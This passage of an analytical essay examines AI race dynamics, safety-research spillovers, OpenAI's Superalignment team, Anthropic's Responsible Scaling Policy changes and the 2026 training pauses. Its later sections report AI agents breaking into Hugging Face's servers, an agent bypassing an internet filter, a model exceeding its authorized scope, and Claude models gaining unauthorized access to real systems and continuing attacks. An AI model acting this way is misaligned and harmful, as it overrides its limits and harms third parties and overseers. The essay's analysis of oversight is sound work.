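These firms can restrain each other because each can see what the other is doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms in their model hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival reacted. This is a reason against using capability gains from safety research only inside the lab, which otherwise seems to be the option that puts the least pressure on rivals. If rivals suspect that the lab's internal models are much better than its products, they may race against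 the capabilities they imagine it has.

Armstrong and colleagues had found that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows anyone's capabilities. The results differ because the teams in their model choose only once. A team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, and no later round can reward it for restraint.

Trust matters as well as visibility. In another model by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm suspects that the other may be the kind of firm that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster, even though each would rather stop if the other did. A careful lab could make the race less dangerous if its rivals believed it would stop, but it will have trouble convincing them if it promises to stop while using every capability gain it finds.

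### Do people respond to a rival's risks?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development over at least five rounds. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

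The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent played no more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. In the fullest, which covered 338 participants, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 80 per cent. If both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Somebody should repeat the experiment with these effects as the registered predictions.

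If the findings hold up, a careful competitor sets an example that makes its rival more careful, but if the competitor gets ahead, the rival becomes less careful. In the experiment, choosing Safe always made a player slower, so careful players rarely got ahead. A capability gain from safety research would let a lab be both safe and fast, and the experiment did not test how people respond to such a competitor. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas AI developers put other people at risk.

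### Did one lab's releases speed up the others?

After OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, DeepMind reportedly put more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their companies to do the same, but company leaders were not interested. Google's leaders changed their minds after ChatGPT's commercial success, when they could see a threat to the business. This suggests that a lab provokes its rivals more by selling an improvement than by having one, though two events can't establish a rule.

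A clear reaction to Anthropic is harder to find. In 2023 it offered a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT could, and OpenAI raised its own limit later that year. The increase looks like a response to Anthropic, though OpenAI may well have been working on longer inputs already, since they were an obvious improvement.

Dates can mislead in other ways. A frontier model takes months to train, so a company can't have built one in response to a rival's launch two weeks earlier. But it may have released the model sooner because of that launch, perhaps by shortening its safety tests, which would matter a great deal.

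Changes at the top of capability rankings are no better as evidence that labs react to each other's releases. Suppose two labs each release an improved model every six months, three months apart. The lead could change hands every three months even if neither lab reacted to the other. To show cause and effect, a researcher would need budgets, training schedules and testing plans from before and after a rival's release, and only the companies have those.

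Investment raises a similar problem. Anthropic reportedly told investors in 2023 that it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Amazon has since invested $8 billion in the company. Some of this money would have gone to other AI developers if Anthropic had not existed, so only the rest adds to the race. Nobody seems to have worked out how much that is.

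There is also a little evidence about restraint. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, but this delayed the public race by a few months at most, because ChatGPT came out that November. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, the heads of three rival companies endorsed the idea within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. Sinha pointed out that companies give up nothing by endorsing a slowdown without naming a limit.

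*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not even in the racer's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race. This is plausible, and it fits both the experiment and Google's reaction to ChatGPT. But the size of the effect matters more than its direction. If a rival is already spending all the money it can raise, another strong model may hardly change its behaviour.

### Did careful founders add racers?

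Critics within the AI safety community say that people worried about AI safety have done more than anyone else to create the race they fear. DeepMind's founders included people worried about superintelligence. Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI partly because they didn't trust DeepMind under Google's ownership, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust its leaders. Each new lab attracted money and staff by promising to be more careful than the last, and each added a competitor to the race.

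The critics blame Anthropic's founders for their earlier work at OpenAI as well as for adding another company to the race. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3 there. He reportedly argued for making the models larger as fast as possible but delaying their release to allow time to make them safe, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. In January 2020, he and several other future Anthropic founders published "scaling laws" that showed how language models improve with more data, computing power and size. OpenAI then sold access to GPT-3 sooner than Amodei had wanted. If this account is right, his group gave OpenAI a lead and then lost control of how the company used it.

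The models support part of this case. In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding a third team makes disaster more likely on average. A new team made up of the leader's former staff should be worse still, because it also narrows the leader's advantage. The critics add that safety researchers find it harder to object to a race when people they know and respect are taking part in it.

Defenders reply that the race had already begun. When Anthropic started in 2021, OpenAI had a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft and was selling access to GPT-3. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have gone on building powerful models there, so some of their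 contribution to the race would have happened anyway.

The count of 72 programmes is weak evidence, because a programme can have the right ambition but lack the money or computers to compete. Even Google and Meta, which had both, were not yet trying very hard in 2020. The reply is more convincing for 2021, when OpenAI was clearly racing, than for 2019, when some of Anthropic's founders were helping it start racing.

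The critics' argument also has a gap. OpenAI would probably have had a longer lead if the founders had stayed, but that would have reduced risk only if OpenAI had used the lead for safety. The founders left because they doubted it would, and most of their critics doubt it too. It might have been better to leave and campaign against scaling, or to do safety research somewhere that didn't build frontier models. Whether that would have slowed anyone down depends on how easily OpenAI could have replaced them.

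Founding a lab is also a different decision from using a capability gain that comes out of its safety research. An existing lab doesn't add a competitor when it improves its model, though it may change the gaps between competitors. Someone could think founding Anthropic was a mistake and still want it to use a particular discovery now.

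## Does using spillovers change what a safety programme works on?

Using capability gains from safety research can affect a lab's own choice of projects as well as its rivals. If profitable safety projects bring their teams money and status, researchers may start choosing projects for their commercial value. A simple calculation suggests that this does little harm if commercial value counts for much less than safety value in these choices, but a great deal if it counts for more. OpenAI's best-known safety team did lose out in the competition for computing power, but there is little public evidence that any frontier lab picks its safety projects for their commercial value.

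### How the loop would work

The feared process has four steps:

1. A safety project produces a capability gain, and the lab builds it into a product that earns money.
2. Managers reward the team with promotions, new staff and computing power.
3. Researchers remember this when they propose their next projects, and favour topics that might produce another gain. Managers approve more of these proposals.
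4. Projects without such gains lose staff and computing power. Some of the people who cared most about them leave, so fewer people argue for them next time.

Suppose one team studies how to train models with unreliable labels, and another studies a kind of deception that appears once in a million conversations. The first team's work might save the company several million dollars a year, while the second team can report only whether it found anything worrying. A manager with enough spare processors for one team could in good faith give them to the first.

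Using spillovers would change which safety problems the lab tries to solve. Outsiders would find this hard to see, because every project the lab funds could still be real safety research.

### How much safety value would the lab lose?

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Each proposed project has a safety value *s* and a capability value *c*. Both follow bell curves with the same spread, and a project's safety value tells you nothing about its capability value. The lab funds a fixed share of the proposals, choosing those with the highest score:

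score = s + w·c

The weight *w* is how much the lab cares about capability value. At *w* = 0 it chooses on safety alone, and at *w* = 1 it cares about both equally. The safety value it obtains, as a share of the maximum, is:

1 / √(1 + w²)

The maximum is what the lab would get by choosing on safety alone, and zero is what it would get by choosing at random. The formula gives the correlation between a project's safety value and its score. As *w* grows, more of the variation in scores comes from capability, so a high score is a weaker sign of a valuable safety project. For example, if a lab funds the best 20 of 100 proposals on safety alone, their average safety value will be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average for all 100. If it chooses with *w* = 1, the difference will be about 1.0.

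If safety value and capability value have a correlation *r*, the share becomes:

(1 + wr) / √(1 + w² + 2wr)

| Weight on capability (*w*) | Useful safety work tends not to pay (*r* = −0.5) | No relation (*r* = 0) | Useful safety work tends to pay (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 89% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 2 | 0% | 45% | 76% |

With no correlation, the lab loses only 2 per cent of the safety value at *w* = 0.2. At *w* = 0.5 it loses 11 per cent and gets 45 per cent of the capability value it could have had by choosing for capability alone. Most managers would accept that trade, and they might be right to. But the loop raises *w* a little each time, and going from 1 to 2 reduces safety value by more than twice as much as going from 0 to 0.5.

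Nobody has measured the correlation *r* for research projects, and it probably differs between fields. The April 2026 experiment with weak teachers suggests a high value, while the August fixes for deception and other failures suggest a lower one. One general reason to expect a positive correlation is that a safety method protects people only if developers use it, and they may never use one that makes a model much worse or more expensive.

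The same formula applies to labs that fear spillovers. A lab that avoids projects likely to produce capability gains has a negative *w*. At *w* = −1 it also gets only 71 per cent of the safety value, or 50 per cent if *r* is 0.5. It would therefore lose less safety value by doing those projects and shelving any capability gains it finds.

The model is too favourable to the lab in one respect, because it assumes that managers know both values. They can usually estimate savings on labels more accurately than they can estimate how much a study of deception reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose half of the variation in their safety estimates is random error, and they discount those estimates to allow for it. With *w* = 1 and no correlation, the lab would then get 58 per cent of the maximum safety value achievable with those estimates, compared with 71 per cent when managers know both values.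 This would happen even if managers cared no more about money than before, because they would trust the commercial figures more.

### Automation favours work with quick feedback

Automated researchers make this problem worse because they improve fastest when they can try many ideas and get a reliable score for each. In the August experiments, Chen and colleagues allowed each method about half an hour of training and each agent up to 48 hours of work, so an agent could train at most about 96 models one after another. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked alone for two days, the same agent would see the result of only one attempt.

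Chen and colleagues raise this concern themselves, writing that harder failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Alignment might then keep improving, but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Some failures are so new or rare that they have no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve.

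Prices have the same effect. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of the language model and $150 an hour for each human researcher. If agents can replace people only on problems where results can be scored quickly, those problems become much cheaper to work on, and even a lab with *w* = 0 will fund more of them.

This drift towards measurable work differs from a drift towards profitable work. The August fixes were easy to score, but their only obvious commercial benefit was cheaper safety training. A lab that shelved every capability gain would still be tempted to work on whatever its agents could measure. But much capabilities research is very easy to measure, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. If a lab uses a spillover to improve its agents, they may therefore speed up capabilities research more than the safety research that produced the spillover.

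Automation could also free people to work on the slow problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. A lab could then move its researchers from problems that agents handle well to problems that have no benchmark yet. It would have to do this deliberately, because those researchers would produce fewer results than before.

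### What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. One source said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent, which could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

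Four people who worked on or closely with the OpenAI team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever put the team's share of the company's computing power at between 1 and 2 per cent, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

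These percentages are hard to compare because the promise referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, while the later figure refers to its total computing power. If the promise meant 5 per cent a year, 1 to 2 per cent was between a fifth and two-fifths of the promised amount, or more if OpenAI's total had grown. On the most generous reading, OpenAI was on schedule when it disbanded the team, but the team's members evidently didn't understand the promise that way.

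The case supports the last step of the loop, in which safety work loses resources to work that earns money. It gives less support to the idea that a lab favours safety projects with commercial uses. The team's main published experiment, the original weak-to-strong study, had commercial potential, so OpenAI would probably have favoured this team if it had been funding safety research for its spillovers.

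Office politics is another possible explanation for the team's problems with computing power. Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, and Altman soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after that, although another said they had existed from the start. When Sutskever left, the team also lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

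OpenAI's next steps were closer to the feared change in research direction. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, described an approach that emphasised testing models under development much more than theories of how to make future models safe. The company also told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it would move them to other groups. The change left fewer people whose job was to defend research that no current product needed. However, there are good scientific reasons to test real models, and safety researchers in other groups may have more influence on products.

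### Departures, staffing and monitoring

Staff departures can change a programme as much as budgets do. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left OpenAI, including Leike and Sutskever. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. However, OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the eight over alleged leaks, so not all of them left in protest.

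Altman's own explanation for the departures has little to do with revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that he said in the New Yorker article that his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety. If a chief executive's taste decides which researchers stay, shelving capability gains won't protect a safety programme.

A dispute in October 2026 is even harder to interpret. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Mikita Balesni, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. Support for this kind of work is a good test of a lab's priorities, because the work may restrict how the lab builds its models and is unlikely to make them more capable. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to the Associated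 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also said it continues to invest significant resources in monitoring. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

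There is also evidence against drift. OpenAI says that new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That is a large expense for something customers don't buy, though the money goes to supervising existing models, not to research. It also came a month after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company may pay for safety after a public embarrassment but still neglect dangers that haven't yet caused one.

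The 77 per cent growth in OpenAI's safety and alignment staff time during 2026 also counts against the idea that safety work is disappearing, but it doesn't show whether the work is moving towards profitable subjects. To find out, a lab could ask independent researchers to score its past proposals for safety value and for commercial value, without telling them which ones it had funded. The lab could then estimate *w* from how much each score influenced its funding decisions, and repeat this every year to see whether *w* was rising.

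### Can profitable safety work pay for the rest?

Supporters of spillovers reply that profitable safety work attracts extra investment, which can pay for research with no commercial use. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* helps show when that is likely. In this model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, its "safety budget", to make its AI safer. Someone who wants more safety can look for methods that sacrifice less usefulness, or try to increase the developer's safety budget.

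The first case is a reasonable developer in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks disaster would follow if a competitor caught up. If extra progress is worth less and less to this developer, a capability gain lets it put more work into safety. Suppose it can do 100 units of work a year and needs 80 to stay ahead, which leaves 20 for safety. If it finds a way to do 110 units with the same resources, it can put 30 into safety, 50 per cent more than before. But if the competitor gets the same gain, the developer needs 88 units to stay ahead and has only 22 for safety, an increase of 10 per cent. Redwood Research makes the same point without the numbers.

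This extra money has to make up for any drift in how the lab chooses projects. If safety value and capability value are uncorrelated, a lab with *w* = 1 needs 41 per cent more safety projects to get the same total safety value, and a lab with *w* = 0.5 needs 12 per cent more. These figures assume that the average proposal is worth nothing and that more money brings in more proposals of the same quality. In the example, the extra money more than makes up for the drift at *w* = 1 while the capability gain stays secret, but once the gain has spread, the money doesn't quite make up for the drift even at *w* = 0.5.

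The example also assumes that the lab spends its whole surplus on safety. A company that always wants more capability would spend it on its next model. If investors provide money because a safety method is profitable, that money may only pay for more work on the same method. A method that makes a model both safer and more useful needs no safety budget, because the developer would adopt it for its usefulness alone. Product teams would probably have done much of that work anyway, so safety researchers may add more by working on problems that no customer will pay to solve.

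Redwood Research's second case is a developer that cares less about the risks but gives in to people who care more, such as employees who might resign. If those people choose well, they will ask for whatever adds the most safety with the least burden on the developer. The model no longer applies when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is dangerous. The developer will then favour measures that satisfy its staff, regulators or outside assessors with little effort, whether or not they reduce risk much. This could happen even at a lab that gained nothing from its safety research.

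Imagining an AI company's position can also skew the work of researchers outside the labs. The post's author thinks it was a useful discipline, because company staff often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions. But the author worries that it led to too much thought about what people with little influence can achieve, and too little about how to bring about major changes in how developers handle catastrophically dangerous AI. Redwood Research has no frontier model to sell, so any such effect arose without a reward for capability gains.

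## What must a lab that uses its spillovers promise, and have such promises held?

A lab that builds capability gains from its safety research into its products asks other people to accept some extra risk now in return for safety research, and for restraint later if the danger grows. This exchange is fair only if somebody can hold the lab to its side. The case for using spillovers depends on six promises, and between them Anthropic and OpenAI have made some version of nearly all six. The promises that required little sacrifice have mostly held. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment before its most demanding parts took effect, and OpenAI's newest statement of principles omits its promise to help a safer rival. Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026, but mainly because of accidents.

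### The six promises

Each promise covers a point where the argument for using spillovers would otherwise break down.

| Promise | Why the case fails without it | How an outsider could check it | What tempts the lab to drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on how far it pushes the frontier | The argument is mostly about keeping up; with no limit it would justify any lead | Compare each release with the best rival model on sale that day | The best model wins customers and recruits |
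| Secrecy about the gains | Using a gain is supposed to help the careful lab, but publishing it helps everyone | Hard from outside; someone must compare what the lab found with what it published | Researchers want credit, and papers attract recruits |
| A stated share of the proceeds for safety | Revenue is supposed to pay for research that no customer would fund | Audit spending and computer use against a definition fixed in advance | The next model always needs the money |
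| A condition under which it stops | The lab offers restraint later, and without a condition "later" never comes | Repeat the lab's tests and compare the results with a published threshold | A rival is close, or the results are unclear |
| Outside verification | Public information is enough to check very little of the above | The assessor reports what access it had and what the lab refused | Assessors may find embarrassing things or leak secrets |
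| Governance that survives investors | Whoever controls the company can rewrite everything else | Read the voting rules and find out who can dismiss the chief executive | Frontier models cost more than most companies can raise on their own terms |

The simplest way for a lab to avoid advancing the frontier is to promise not to release anything more capable than the best model a rival already sells. Suppose the best rival model scores 150 on some general index of ability, top scores rise by one point a month, and a spillover takes the lab's new model to 153. The lab would have to release a weaker version or wait about three months, losing sales in the meantime.

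Such a rule covers only releases, and a lab may be further ahead in private. In a 2026 report on models that had broken into outsiders' systems during tests, Anthropic disclosed that one of them was an internal research model roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5. A lab that wants a lead so that it can slow down later can't accept the rule. It would have to say instead how large a lead it wants and when it will start using that lead to slow down.

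Secrecy poses a different problem, because a method that makes models safer does the most good if every developer uses it. A lab that hides all its spillovers therefore also hides some of its best safety work. It needs a rule for deciding whether to publish methods that improve both safety and capabilities, and someone outside the team that wants to publish should apply it.

A stopping condition must specify what result triggers it, who decides if the evidence is unclear, and whether rivals' behaviour can excuse the lab from stopping. Most of the dispute over Anthropic's policy has been about the last point.

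### When has a lab broken its word?

People who accuse a lab of breaking a promise may mean quite different things:

- **A broken promise:** the lab acts against a commitment that is still in force.
- **A changed policy:** the lab withdraws or rewrites the commitment before acting against it.
- **A mistaken impression:** listeners believed that the lab had committed itself, but nobody can point to words that did so.

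Changing a policy is more honest than breaking a promise, but it can do the same damage. If a lab can rewrite a promise whenever keeping it becomes hard, the promise restrains the lab only while it is easy to keep. So it matters whether the original terms allowed the change, and how close the lab was to having to give something up to keep its promise.

### What Anthropic let people believe about the frontier

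Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 without having publicly promised to. The company probably gave up a great deal by letting ChatGPT reach the market first, although nobody knew then how popular chatbots would become.

Around that time, several people came to believe that Anthropic's policy was to hold back. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, thought the company had committed to not advancing the frontier. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested early, reportedly thought the same. The writer Gwern, who discussed the subject with Dario Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell access only to second-best models and wait for somebody else to go first. The case for using spillovers depends on almost exactly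 this limit.

Anthropic's early releases fitted Gwern's account. Claude 2 accepted longer inputs than GPT-4 but was clearly weaker. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". GPT-4 was a year old by then, so Opus may not have been a large advance, but Anthropic was no longer waiting for another lab to release a more capable model first.

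Some Anthropic employees replied that there had never been an explicit commitment, only something the company had generally tried to do a couple of years earlier. Other explanations range from investors reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei choosing words that would reassure them without committing him to anything. Nobody has published a document or recording that would settle the matter, and it isn't clear that Gwern took the plan as a promise.

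The public evidence suggests that Anthropic gave the impression of a limit but did not break a promise. Several well-informed people came away with the same impression, though, so it is hard to blame the listeners alone. A company that raises money partly on its reputation for caution should correct an investor who thinks it has promised more than it has. If Anthropic had written the limit down, it would have had to announce that it was dropping it.

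In the same month as the release, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, described a change in the company's strategy. Anthropic had once thought carefully about when to release each model. Now it would write commitments into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules on which safeguards must accompany which capabilities, and then train and sell whatever those rules allowed. The change was defensible because a limit based on danger makes more sense than one based on what competitors sell. But it meant that nearly all of Anthropic's public restraint now depended on the RSP.

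### The pause clause from 2023 to 2026

In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic planned to make public safety commitments and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. The RSP followed in September 2023 and defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. If a model became capable enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse.

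Anthropic originally wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran "our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Outsiders tended to remember a blunter version. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, understood the pledge to mean that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed it could no longer control them.

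In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary, while customers kept access to existing models. This mattered because a company that can't afford a pause has a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't need one.

Critics object to several changes that Anthropic made before 2026:

- It removed the promise about plans and finances from later versions without announcing it.
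- In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It acknowledged this only in the list of changes for a later version.
- In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer covered theft of a model by employees who had access to the systems that run it.

Anthropic might have good technical reasons for some of these policy changes. The timing of the May change is the most troubling, because Opus 4 was the first model the company applied ASL-3 to.

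The policy did change what Anthropic built, however. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the safeguards in May 2025. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in the post introducing version 3.0 of the RSP that it had done all this "at reasonable costs", so this doesn't show whether the company would keep an expensive promise.

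Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, before Anthropic reached the levels at which it expected the costs to rise. The main differences were these:

| Subject | Original policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Pause training until they catch up | Delay only if Anthropic's leaders judge that two conditions hold |
| Rivals carry on regardless | No exception in the pause clause, though Anthropic could revise the policy | No pause without a significant lead |
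| Safeguards for the most dangerous models | Requirements that Anthropic would define later | Recommendations for the whole industry, separate from what Anthropic plans to do regardless |
| Longer-term safety work | Tied to the conditions for training and release | "Nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals that Anthropic grades itself on |

TIME reported that a delay requires Anthropic's leaders to believe both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the new policy's argument that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". According to Firstpost, the company confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" and cited stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation.

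The company's own post gives a fuller explanation. Anthropic's tests could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had meanwhile moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Some of the higher-level safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a policy research organisation, described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" in a report, and thought it would probably need help from the national security services.

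Anthropic points out that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than that. Anthropic also took on new duties, including a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and on the gaps between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic's existing models did not yet require such a review when the policy came out.

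Whether this broke a promise depends on what one thinks the promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic was always free to revise the RSP. The RSP also warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the old arrangement as a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered safety commitments from any lab worthless.

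Version 3.0 was a change of policy, since Anthropic announced it in advance, gave reasons and acted within the original terms. But a promise to pause is most valuable when rivals don't pause, and version 3.0 removes the promise in that case. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competitors were also blazing ahead in 2023, when Anthropic wrote the original clause, so if that is a sufficient reason to carry on, it was already sufficient then.

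Anthropic's argument about a less safe world has some merit. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leading developer that keeps to a minimum level of safety can make disaster more or less likely, depending on how high the minimum is and how the rival behaves. The new policy leaves that judgement to Anthropic's leaders.

The new condition also means a lab that uses every spillover to stay level with its competitors never has to pause, because the pause clause applies only if the lab has a significant lead. This fits the plan of using a lead to slow down and work on safety, but it rewards leaders who underestimate their lead.

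### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some work in 2026 without waiting for the other to agree. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

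OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

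Delaying a flagship product is expensive, so the pauses are some of the best evidence that a frontier lab will give up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence that labs keep promises, because they followed visible failures and the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to start again. A danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing accident might not have led to a pause.

The pauses do weaken the claim that no company can stop alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that senior staff at several labs signed a statement in July that competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down. Within two months, two of the leading labs had each stopped part of their work for weeks. Stopping for a year would be much harder, and because both labs paused in the same summer, neither gave the other much chance to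 get ahead. But competition law is no excuse for refusing to stop alone, since even the customers suing the four companies over their alleged joint slowdown don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety.

### Why a lab's own account isn't enough

Anthropic's investigation of its security incidents shows why the other promises need outside verification. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, staff assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

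The company also corrected its interpretation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

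The first account may well have been an honest mistake made in a hurry. It was also more comfortable for Anthropic, and an outsider who had only the company's summary could not have corrected it. METR's agreement is much better. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both Anthropic and METR must agree to extend it.

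This episode also shows a problem with stopping conditions. Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A lab that promises to stop if its tests find a certain danger will keep going, in good faith, if the tests miss it. Outside testers could miss it too, but they would have less reason to stop looking.

### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the most generous promise of any of these companies. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it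 worried that the late stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

A clause like this would be a strong reassurance from a lab that uses spillovers, because the lab would eventually hand its gains to a safer competitor. But the clause doesn't say who decides whether a rival shares OpenAI's values or who estimates the rival's chance of success, which leaves both judgments to OpenAI. It also applies only if the rival would reach AGI first, so OpenAI never has to stop competing while it expects to win. OpenAI said it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but it does not appear to have announced any.

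*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI but left out the Charter's clause about stepping aside. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and the company had not made clear whether it still applied. The clause has neither held nor failed, because it has not been tested.

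Altman did not explain the omission. One possible reason appears in a blog post from the same month, where he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. Someone with that view might not want to help a single project win. His principles replace the missing sentence with a looser expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. They also include a promise to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but dropping the Charter's most demanding sentence without comment was a poor start to keeping it.

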